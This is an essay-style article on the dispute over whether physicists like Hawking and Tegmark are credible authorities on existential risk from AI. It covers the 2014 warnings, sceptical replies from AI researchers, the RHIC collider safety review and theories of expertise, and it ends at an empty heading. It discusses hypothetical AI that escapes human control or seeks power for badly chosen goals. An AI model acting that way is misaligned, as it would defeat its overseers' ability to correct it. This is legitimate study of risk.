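# Disputes over whether physicists are credible authorities on AI risk

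## The warnings, the people and the question in dispute

Since 2014 a few eminent physicists have warned in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation. The best known are Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge theoretical physicist who died in 2018, and Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Several prominent AI researchers rejected the warnings, and some of them, or the reporters who quoted them, also objected that a warning deserves little weight if the person giving it does not work in AI (the credential objection). The dispute changed in 2023, when some of the most distinguished AI researchers began to give the same warnings.

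An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually recovered. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that can only play chess does not count, even if it beats every grandmaster.

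*Machine learning* (ML) means building systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer gives a program thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its sorting matches theirs. Current AI uses this method. An *ML insider* is someone who does research or engineering in machine learning, whatever their degree. A *physicist advocate* is someone known for work in physics who publicly warns of existential risk from AI.

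### The article of 2014

The first of the famous warnings grew out of a talk by Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote an AI textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. Its first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, but reached no firm conclusion. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that by 2010 many people had begun to think superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but most of them were outside mainstream AI research. By 2013 he had come to think this was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

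That November he tried the idea out on an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at an art museum in south London. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people invent faster-than-light travel, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose the last. He then asked what the world would do if the aliens announced that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and contrasted the likely pandemonium with the mild response to the prospect of superintelligence.

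The warnings reached a wider audience after the film *Transcendence* was released in April 2014. In it, activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp, whose mind then runs on a supercomputer and threatens to take over the world. National Public Radio called Russell for an interview about the film while he was at a conference in Iceland, and he saw it in Boston on his way home. On 19 April, the *Huffington Post* published a piece on the film by Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist who had won the Nobel Prize in 2004. The British newspaper *The Independent* published much the same text on 1 May.

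Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, began with the pace of progress, describing self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri as early symptoms of an arms race in information technology. They wrote that the gains could be enormous, and mentioned an end to war, disease and poverty. They listed the dangers from nearest to most distant, starting with autonomous weapons, then economic upheaval, then the possibility that people would lose control of the machines altogether.

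That last step depended on machines that outthink people being possible, and they appealed to physics to argue that they are. They wrote that no physical law stops particles from being arranged in ways that compute better than human brains. Physicists are well placed to make this claim, and it is hard to fault, because a brain is a physical object and anyone who thinks it marks the upper limit of computation needs to explain why. But the claim is only that such machines are possible, like a tunnel under the Atlantic, which nobody has dug. It gives no date or probability for them.

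Hawking and colleagues based their warning of danger on a further premise, taken from the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that machines of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. Such systems, they wrote, might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. The four wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They called the explosive transition possible but did not say how likely they thought it was. They complained that little serious research addressed the problem outside a few non-profit institutes.

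They named four such institutes and had ties to at least two of them. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were among its advisers. Another was Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute, which had not yet held its launch event. The biographical notes under the article listed the authors' professorships, books and prizes but not these connections. The connections don't affect whether the argument is sound, but they were of some use to readers who were asked to trust the authors' judgement.

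One of the article's four authors, Russell, was a leading AI researcher, so it was not only a physicists' warning. Its most quotable parts, the sentence calling success in AI the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last, and the comparison with the aliens, were in his London talk. The disciplines also overlap in his case, since he studied physics at Oxford before his doctorate at Stanford, according to TIME. Still, the public heard it as Hawking's warning. *The Independent* put only Hawking's name at the head of the piece, and eight days later the radio host Warren Olney, in *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), presented the warning as coming from "the world-renowned physicist".

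Russell was unusual among his colleagues in signing such a warning, and he had already explained why to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014) records several reasons for AI researchers' silence on long-term risk. The subject had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers sometimes took talk of danger as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Work on distant risks also took time away from current projects, and nobody had a technical framework for studying them rigorously. A panel of the field's main professional association had looked at the risks a few years earlier and concluded, chiefly, that the technology was too far off to matter yet. So people were already judging the worry by the standing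 of those who held it before Hawking became involved, and the field's silence in 2014 was weak evidence that its members had examined the danger and found it small.

### Hawking on the BBC, and a new institute

Hawking repeated the warning on 2 December 2014, when a BBC interviewer asked him about the new system that predicted his next words and so let him speak faster. Intel had built it with help from the machine-learning firm SwiftKey. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he said the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, but that he feared AI that could match or surpass people: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said such a system would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. His argument repeats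 Good's premise and adds a remark about evolution, but offers no new evidence.

The BBC sought a more cheerful opinion from Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversational program Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help to solve many of the world's problems. He also expected full AI within decades, and said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. He and the physicist hardly differed on whether the danger was possible, but Carpenter was more hopeful about the outcome.

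Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Meia Chita-Tegmark; and Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) describes FLI's mission as supporting work on "safeguarding life" and on hopeful visions of the future in the face of new technologies, including biotechnology and AI. Hawking joined as a founding member of the scientific advisory board, according to FLI's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*.

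The launch took place at MIT on 24 May 2014, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists two geneticists, a scholar of the digital economy, and two speakers on AI. Wilczek covered near-term AI and autonomous weapons and Tallinn covered the long term, but neither was an AI researcher. A critic could fairly have cited the event as an example of outsiders explaining AI to the public. The institute soon sought out AI researchers, and in January 2015 it brought them to a conference in Puerto Rico, which produced an open letter on research priorities.

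Aguirre is now the institute's president and chief executive, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*. Tegmark chairs it and is still a professor at MIT, according to TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026), but his research has moved from cosmology to machine learning.

### The AI researchers

By May 2015, Russell was writing that Hawking and the technology entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates had issued months of dire warnings, and that people in mainstream AI dismissed the warnings. He wrote this in the abstract for a Cambridge lecture, which CRASSH's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015) reproduces. Four of the sceptics matter most in this dispute.

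In 2014, Yann LeCun had just become the first head of Facebook's AI laboratory while remaining a professor at New York University. He is still a professor there, but left the company, by then called Meta, at the end of 2025 to start his own firm, AMI Labs. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had started Google's deep-learning project and co-founded the teaching company Coursera, became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014. He now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI and an investment fund. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, was then chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics. He has since co-founded another robot company, Robust.AI, where he is chief technology officer. Ng and Brooks both publicly answered the warnings within a year of the *Independent* article. Melanie Mitchell, who joined the argument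 later, was a professor of computer science at Portland State University in 2014 and is now a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems.

The other two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are researchers who publicly changed sides. In 2014 Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google. He left Google in 2023 and is now an emeritus professor at Toronto. He also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, which makes him hard to classify by discipline. Bengio was already a professor at the Université de Montréal in 2014 and still is. Since 2025 he has also led LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most recent progress. The three disagree about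 AI risk, so scientific rank within AI does not settle the dispute.

### Three questions

People who argue about whether to listen to Hawking or Tegmark may be asking whether the warning is true, whether the speaker's word is evidence that it is true, or whether others should spend time on what he has to say.

A case from the history of physics, which Russell recounts for a different purpose, shows that someone whose word carries little weight can still deserve a hearing. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His word was good evidence, because few people knew more about the nucleus, but he was wrong. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had recently fled from Germany, read the report in *The Times*, went for a walk and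 thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If he had stood up at the meeting the next day and said only that Rutherford was mistaken, his word would have counted for little against Rutherford's. He would still have deserved a hearing, because he had a mechanism that others could examine. One famous mistake does not show that experts are usually wrong, and people who remember Szilard tend to forget the many others who contradicted the leading physicists and were mistaken.

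The credential objection concerns whether a physicist's warning is evidence of risk, and probability theory can make it more exact. A person's statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that they would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener puts the odds that AI poses a serious existential risk at 1 to 9, or 10 per cent, and thinks a certain speaker is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the risk is real. The listener should then move to odds of 2 to 9, about 18 per cent. If the speaker is equally likely to raise the alarm either way, the listener should stay at 10 per cent. People who raise the credential objection are in effect saying that physicists are close to this second case. That may be right, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 10 per cent, so a critic who thinks the danger is small has to make an argument about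 AI itself.

The same reasoning limits how much support the warners can claim from their numbers. Four signatures on one text should not be counted as four independent findings. To the extent that the three physicists took their view of AI from Russell, or from the same small circle of institutes, their signatures show that three able people found the case persuasive. That is some evidence for the case, but much weaker than if each had reached it alone.

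In practice people seldom keep the questions apart. In *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*, David Dowe, an information technology academic at Monash University in Australia, responded sympathetically to the BBC interview. He welcomed the fact that someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised the issue, and thought that it deserved a quick response. Hawking's high profile made the public likely to listen, but only credibility would be a reason to believe him, and his critics doubted that he had it on this subject. Dowe offered better evidence when he quoted Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, who had written in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not in prospect soon but that the dangers they posed were "very serious", and that many people ought to think about them before the machines arrived.

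## The objection that the warners did not work in AI

Several AI researchers answered the warnings in interviews, and in some of these the journalist, not the researcher, said that Hawking did not know the field. For example, in *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview with Ng on the news site Fusion (later renamed Splinter), the reporter calls Hawking and Musk "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Ng's quoted answers mention neither man. He called himself one of "those of us shipping AI technology", which hints at the same objection, but he based his argument on the state of the technology.

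Ng saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that would "turn evil". He said human-level AI would need very different algorithms and ideas, and he gave machine translation as evidence. Translation systems had by then processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a small fraction of it, so people had to be learning in some other way. He compared work on preventing evil AI with work on overpopulation on Mars, which may become a pressing problem once people have colonised the planet but which nobody can usefully work on now. He said dangerous AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, though he did not know, and he worried more about jobs.

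Bengio complained of "fear-mongering" in the March 2015 issue of Popular Science. According to the magazine's article *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, he thought it would confuse the public and might drive away investors and students, and he feared that someone who believed the claims might attack AI researchers. The magazine, not Bengio, suggested that Musk and Hawking lacked a solid understanding of the research.

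Physicists already had some experience of the danger Bengio described. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, tells how two of his colleagues published an article about a particle accelerator at Berkeley, which mentioned that physicists had once met behind closed doors to consider whether its experiments might destroy the Earth. The FBI then put both men on its bomb watch list in case the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists, targeted them. Nobody found their names among the Unabomber's papers. Harm of this kind is a reason to word a warning carefully, but it does not affect whether the warning is true.

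Ten months later, Bengio made a technical objection in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). Asked about the idea that AI could start to improve itself and escape control, he said, "It's not how AI is built these days." He said machine-learning systems acquired information slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in specialised ways. He thought people grossly overestimated recent progress, which owed much to more data and computing power. But he also said that society should discuss the consequences of AI, and that for the foreseeable future he worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He later changed his mind about the danger of AI escaping control.

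LeCun was more interested in what a superintelligent machine would want. He took questions on Quora around the middle of 2016, and City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* reported his answers. He said of an existential threat that people "would have to be very stupid to let that happen", though he did not call it impossible. He argued that the will to dominate is human and that machines would have it only if people built it in. He also argued that if one AI did become dangerous, people could build a second to destroy it, and that with equal computing resources the second would win, as a shark or a virus can kill a more intelligent human. The reporter mentioned Hawking and Musk, but LeCun's quoted answers name neither. In April 2017 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that researchers were "still quite far" from general AI, and *Facebook AI Chief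 Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) gave his estimate as decades.

In 2016 the Boston radio station WBUR introduced Brooks, in *'We Hardly Understand Anything'*, as the best person to talk to about robots, who would explain why Hawking and Musk were wrong. Brooks made the credential objection himself in July 2017, when the technology site TechCrunch asked him about Musk's latest warning. He named Hawking and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and said that the people who called AI an existential threat had one thing in common: "they don't work in AI themselves." He said that those who did work in it knew how hard it was to turn anything into a product. The blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* reproduces the exchange. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* also carried the remark, with similar views from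 robotics executives at Toyota and Amazon.

Spelled out, the objection is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who build AI know best what it can do, now and in the future.
2. Whether AI endangers humanity depends mainly on that knowledge.
3. The people who give the warnings lack it.
4. Their warnings therefore deserve little weight.

### What builders can foresee

Builders know more than other people about the systems they have built. Ng could explain where machine translation fell short, and Hawking probably could not have. Brooks usefully pointed out that when a person does something very well, we rightly infer a wider competence. People were wrong, he said, to make the same inference when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champions of the board game Go. A program that plays Go superbly may be able to do nothing else, and someone who has spent years getting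 robots to work is less likely to forget this.

Knowing how present systems work is a weaker guide to what later ones will do. When Rutherford called atomic power moonshine in September 1933, he was right about the nuclear reactions physicists knew. Most of the particles they fired at nuclei missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. His prediction failed because of a process nobody had yet thought of, Szilard's chain reaction, which needed an element whose nuclei give off more neutrons when a neutron strikes them. In 1939 physicists found that uranium would work, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

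Ng could be surprised in the same way Rutherford was. He saw no path to danger "from the stuff we work on today", and thought human-level AI required ideas nobody had yet had. If he was right, his knowledge of existing algorithms was little help in predicting when those ideas would come. A researcher who has watched a field for twenty years has some sense of its pace, but Rutherford had watched his for longer and was still surprised.

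Rutherford's mistake is a hand-picked case, though, and there is also a case in nuclear physics where the specialists dismissed a danger and were right. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, judges that their analysis fairly definitively refuted the possibility. Szilard was himself a physicist, so his success shows that an eminent specialist can miss what a colleague sees. AI researchers have also been wrong in the opposite direction. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. It is fair to conclude that builders forecast their own field poorly, but the Rutherford story does not show whether outsiders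 do better.

By October 2026 machines can do some of the things that the researchers said they could not. Bengio had told Knight that a machine would understand language when people could ask it any question about a paragraph and get a reasonable answer, and that this was still far off. Ordinary chatbots now do this routinely, and they translate between English and Chinese far better than the systems Ng described. Bengio deserves some credit for also saying that the field lacked a way to learn without human labels, since these chatbots learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. His remark about self-improvement has dated more. Programmers, including those who work on new AI systems, now have language models write much of their code, although people still direct the work, whereas the machine Good imagined would improve itself without human direction.

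The long-range forecasts cannot be judged yet. Hawking said in 2015 that computers would overtake humans within the next hundred years, or by 2115. Ng's heavily hedged forecast of hundreds or thousands of years was about a different event, AI turning evil. The decades in LeCun's forecast have not passed either. Progress since 2015 makes Hawking's date look more plausible than it did to many people then, but allowing a century made his forecast a fairly safe one.

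### From what AI can do to whether it is dangerous

Knowledge of how to build AI bears most directly on how soon powerful AI might arrive, and less on whether people could control it or should prepare for it. Readers of the forum LessWrong noticed this when they discussed Ng's interview under the heading *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). One commenter observed that Ng had argued against Hollywood's version of the danger and against the idea that the danger was close, but had left open whether a very intelligent machine could have goals that conflict with ours.

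Ng was answering a version of the warning that the press had done much to spread. Ingham and Mollard (2014) opened their report on Hawking's BBC remarks with the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the killer robot of *The Terminator*. In the article he signed in 2014, Hawking had asked whether people would be able to control AI. Losing control does not require malice, since a capable machine could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal. Ng could therefore be right that software does not turn evil, and Hawking's question would still need an answer.

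Ng's comparison with Mars is a better argument, because it concerns what anyone can usefully do, but it fails if the warning time is short. Settlers on Mars would see their towns fill up over decades and could respond along the way, whereas a machine that rapidly improved its own design might leave no time to respond. The commenter on LessWrong described the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the problem, as being that nobody knows when such AI will come, so nobody should be confident that there is enough time. Ng could reply that engineers cannot design safeguards for a machine when they have no idea how it will work. That was a serious point in 2015, but judging it requires knowledge of both AI systems and the proposed safety research. Ng was an authority on AI systems but showed no particular familiarity with the safety research.

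LeCun may be right, but his arguments depend even less on his profession. He was well placed to say that a machine-learning system pursues the objective its designers give it, but no system that existed in 2016 could have shown him whether a far more capable one would seek power as a means to some harmless-looking objective. His claim that a specialised AI would defeat a more general one rests on examples of sharks and viruses, so a biologist or a military strategist could assess it as well as he could. His claim that people will not be stupid enough to give a machine too much power depends on companies, governments and the pressures on them, not on how neural networks work.

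LeCun and the warners may also have disagreed less than the headlines suggest. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion says that in one video LeCun accepted that human-level AI would raise important issues once it was near, and thought that people should talk about them but not yet act. If that is right, the dispute was largely about when human-level AI would arrive. An AI builder's opinion on that is useful, though not very useful for forecasts a century ahead.

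### Physicists and the danger of their own machines

The objection also assumes that people who build a thing judge its dangers well. Physicists have been in the builders' position too, including Wilczek, who later signed the 2014 article with Hawking. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Scientific American printed a reader's letter asking whether the collisions might make black holes that would swallow the planet. Wilczek's published reply dismissed black holes but raised the possibility of *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in particles called strange quarks. A strangelet could conceivably convert the ordinary matter around it into more of itself. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story, and the laboratory's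 director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed what would have to be true for strangelets, tiny lumps of strange matter, to be a hazard. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and strangelets would have to last long enough to matter. The collisions would have to produce them. They would also need a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet. The paper gave theoretical reasons for thinking each condition unlikely.

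They then used the Moon as a natural experiment, since cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking it for about five billion years. The panel estimated that some 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei had taken place on its surface, against about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions of gold nuclei in ten years at RHIC. If RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet, the Moon should already have had around 10¹⁷ of them and been destroyed. The panel concluded that evidence, theory or both "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and saw no reason for delay. Its chairman, Robert Jaffe, told the public in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?* that there were "no credible mechanisms" for one. Three physicists associated with CERN, the European laboratory that was planning a similar experiment, argued from the rate at which stars explode. Their paper, *Will relativistic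 heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), found RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, accepted the physics for the sake of argument but disputed the conclusion about safety drawn from it. The Moon's survival gives only an upper limit on the risk, and that limit depends on what one assumes about how strangelets form. The panel had written that its most cautious assumptions left "a comfortable margin of error". On those assumptions, a risk at RHIC of 1 in 10,000 would correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's whole history. The probability that none formed would then be e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so the Moon's survival cannot rule out a risk of that size.

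Kent later guessed that four able physicists wrote this because a calculation about the Moon looked overwhelmingly reassuring. If a catastrophe at RHIC had been nearly certain, the Moon would have had an average of 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of survival would have been e to the power of minus 10,000, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore excludes only a near-certain catastrophe, and anyone who wants to run the machine must also exclude an unlikely one.

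He also converted the upper limits on the risk into expected deaths. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone amounts to 600,000 deaths on average. The main limit that the CERN physicists calculated, 2 in 100 million over ten years, amounts to 120. He pointed out that nobody would have allowed the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. He stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero, but he objected that the physicists had offered them as sufficient reassurance without asking how low a limit ought to be.

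The CERN paper contained a more obvious mistake. It stated that RHIC was safe to run for 500 million years, when it had shown only that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million for each year. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, compares this to calling a house safe for a century because the plain it stands on floods once a century.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel improved its calculation, which lowered its upper limit on the risk to 1 in 100,000. It also removed the word "comfortable" and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The panel stressed that it found the theoretical arguments compelling enough by themselves, a position Kent thought might be defensible. But he understood that the US government had approved the start of the experiments partly because of the first version, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to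 that version.

Some of the critics suspected that the physicists had wanted to reach a reassuring answer. According to Jaffe, whom Johnson quotes, the director would damage the laboratory's reputation if he ignored an "absurd" question, but people would suppose there was a problem if he appointed a panel. Rees wrote that the theorists seemed to have set out to reassure the public. He and the astrophysicist Piet Hut had pioneered the use of cosmic rays to test whether colliders were safe, so he was not an outsider on this subject, as Brooks later thought he was on AI. Impartial specialists are hard to find in such a small field. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), all five members of the group that assessed CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2007 came from CERN's own theory division. Kapusta, a nuclear theorist, was less troubled and thought that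 better communication would calm unreasonable fears. But his own history of the Berkeley accelerator includes a safety committee whose one-page report came about five years after the first experiments.

Engineers can be just as sure of their own machines. In 1997 NASA launched Cassini, a probe to Saturn that carried plutonium and would pass close to Earth on the way. Johnson reports that NASA put the chance of an accident from software error at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely in August 1999. A few weeks later NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because some of its software used English units instead of metric.

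A very small risk estimate is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the real risk is 1 in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. People who have just finished a calculation are poorly placed to estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

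RHIC ran safely from 2000 until February 2026, as the physicists had predicted, but this is weak evidence that they judged the risk well, because a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have run safely too. The episode partly supports the credential objection. Only physicists could work out whether gold nuclei make strangelets, and a critic who knew no physics would have had little to add. Kent was himself a physicist and had some funding from CERN. But the panel's worst errors were about how small a risk has to be to be acceptable, which training in particle physics does not cover, and Kent wanted future assessments to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

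AI researchers in 2015 had much less to go on than the panel. They had no established theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave, and no evidence comparable to the Moon's billions of years of previous trials. Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook, and both companies were investing heavily in AI. The warners had interests too, since they had institutes to promote. Such interests do not make a person wrong, but they do mean that working in the field is a reason to check someone's reassurances as well as to listen to them.

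### Whether the warners lacked the knowledge

Brooks's remark was true of the two scientists he named, since neither Hawking nor Rees did research in AI. But it was false as a claim about everyone who called AI an existential threat. Russell had been writing AI textbooks for two decades and had signed the most famous warning. Even Splinter, in an article about Ng's scepticism, mentioned that Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company DeepMind to Google. This shows that a leading AI developer took the risks seriously, though it falls far short of a prediction of extinction. Most of the famous warners were outsiders because the press reported on people its readers had heard of. Surveys would be needed to show how many researchers privately agreed with them, and Brooks offered no figures.

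The objection also treats building AI as the only way to learn about it. Hawking could read papers and ask Russell questions, and whether that is enough depends on what kind of knowledge is needed to judge the risk. Tegmark has moved his research to machine learning since 2014, so the objection no longer applies to him as it did then, although his warning is much the same. His opinion may carry more weight now, but the move doesn't make the arguments he gave in 2014 any better or worse.

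Brooks also argued that people wrongly infer general ability from skill at Go. This argument is more useful than his remark about credentials because anyone can check it. It counts against people who were frightened by AlphaGo, but not against Hawking, who had told the BBC that present AI was primitive and useful, and that he feared a kind that did not yet exist. The TechCrunch interviewer made much the same point on Musk's behalf, saying that Musk was worried about how intelligent AI was going to be. Brooks replied by asking what behaviour a regulation passed now would change. That is a good question for someone who wants a law, but it does not settle whether the machines Hawking feared would be dangerous.

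## What kind of expertise AI risk calls for

Philosophers and sociologists have studied for decades what a person must know to judge a specialist question, mostly with law courts, medicine and physics in mind. Their distinctions apply fairly well to this dispute.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people who read Hawking's warning and Ng's dismissal did not know enough about AI to judge either. In *Experts*, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how someone in that position can reasonably trust one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the number of other experts on each side, what qualified people think of the two (including their degrees and posts), their interests and biases, and their track records.

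A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but can watch a debate and see whether one speaker keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to his own. Goldman counts that as some evidence that this speaker knows more, though he warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. Newspaper readers in 2015 couldn't watch Hawking and Ng debate in this way, because they had only a few sentences from each.

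Ng had the stronger credentials, at least on machine learning. A credential shows that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and basic facts, so a chair in computer science is good evidence that its holder understands computing. It is much weaker evidence that the holder knows how governments would handle a superintelligent machine, because nobody examines computer scientists on that.

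Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can bias experts. It found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice who consults other members of the field will hear it from them too. For example, researchers may exaggerate their evidence to attract money. Both AI companies and risk institutes could be suspected of this.

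Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. This test works poorly for forecasts of extinction. If the forecast came true, nobody would survive to confirm it, and if it didn't, the risk might still have been real, as with the collider at Brookhaven. Forecasters can build a record only on smaller matters, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year.

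The number of experts on each side matters only if they judge at least partly for themselves. Let H be the claim that AI poses a serious existential risk, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. After adjusting the odds on H for X's belief, a listener should multiply them by the probability that Y agrees with X if H is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if H is false.

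In the earlier example, a listener starts at odds of 1 to 9 and moves to 2 to 9, about 18 per cent, when X raises the alarm. If Y would follow X eight times in ten whether or not the danger is real, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, and so adds nothing. If Y checks X's reasoning, and would agree eight times in ten if the danger is real but six times in ten if it isn't, the odds rise to about 2.7 to 9, or 23 per cent. If Y judged independently and as well as X, they would rise to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a hundred engineers who all learned from the same few teachers that superintelligence is far off.

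Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that the rule about followers is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If Y follows X because Y has often seen X be right, then Y's agreement is evidence that X is reliable. It may be a reason to put more trust in X's opinion about AI, though it isn't a second opinion.

A more general objection is that a layperson can't apply such tests well. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* (2024) accepts that the tests are useful guides, but argues that using them to overcome real doubt about whom to believe would itself take expertise. On AI risk, for example, someone counting experts must first decide whether to include neuroscientists, economists, or people who write about AI safety without building AI systems, and that decision may determine the result. The conflicts of interest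 are easier for a layperson to see, since anyone can find out who employs Ng.

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do original work in a field. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss the field competently with its specialists without being able to do that work.

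Collins himself is the best example. Since the 1970s he has studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, and a review in American Scientist describes him as able to discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise, although he can't perform the experiments or follow the mathematics. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine specialists read both sets of answers. Two took Collins for the physicist, and the other seven couldn't tell which was which.

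A person can understand a field without working in it, so Brooks was wrong if he meant that only builders can. But interactional expertise requires spending a long time among the specialists, not just reading their papers. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) resisted a proposal to loosen the concept to support citizens who want a say in technical decisions. By their standard, Hawking probably lacked interactional expertise in machine learning, since advising institutes concerned with AI risk, as he did, is different from spending years among people who build AI.

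Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, examine what specialists in one field can contribute to another. A particle physicist can bring technical skill to gravitational-wave research, but only after learning enough about the field to talk to its members as an equal. An outsider who hasn't done this can still supply a finished piece of work, such as the solution to a set of equations, for the specialists to use. The 2014 argument that no physical law rules out machines cleverer than people was a contribution of this kind. On everything else, Collins and colleagues class scientists from other fields with ordinary citizens, whose preferences count in a democracy but whose technical opinions carry no special weight.

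They also show how a badly framed question can exclude people with relevant knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive rain fell on sheep pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists treated the problem as one of how radioactive isotopes interact with soil and vegetation. That left out the farmers, who knew how sheep behave on those hills. Collins and colleagues think the right question was about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, and that the farmers were experts on part of it. Brooks framed the question of AI risk in a similarly narrow way. People who work in AI are the only experts if the question is only about what AI can do, but the danger also depends on what people do with it.

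### Trespassing and hybrid questions

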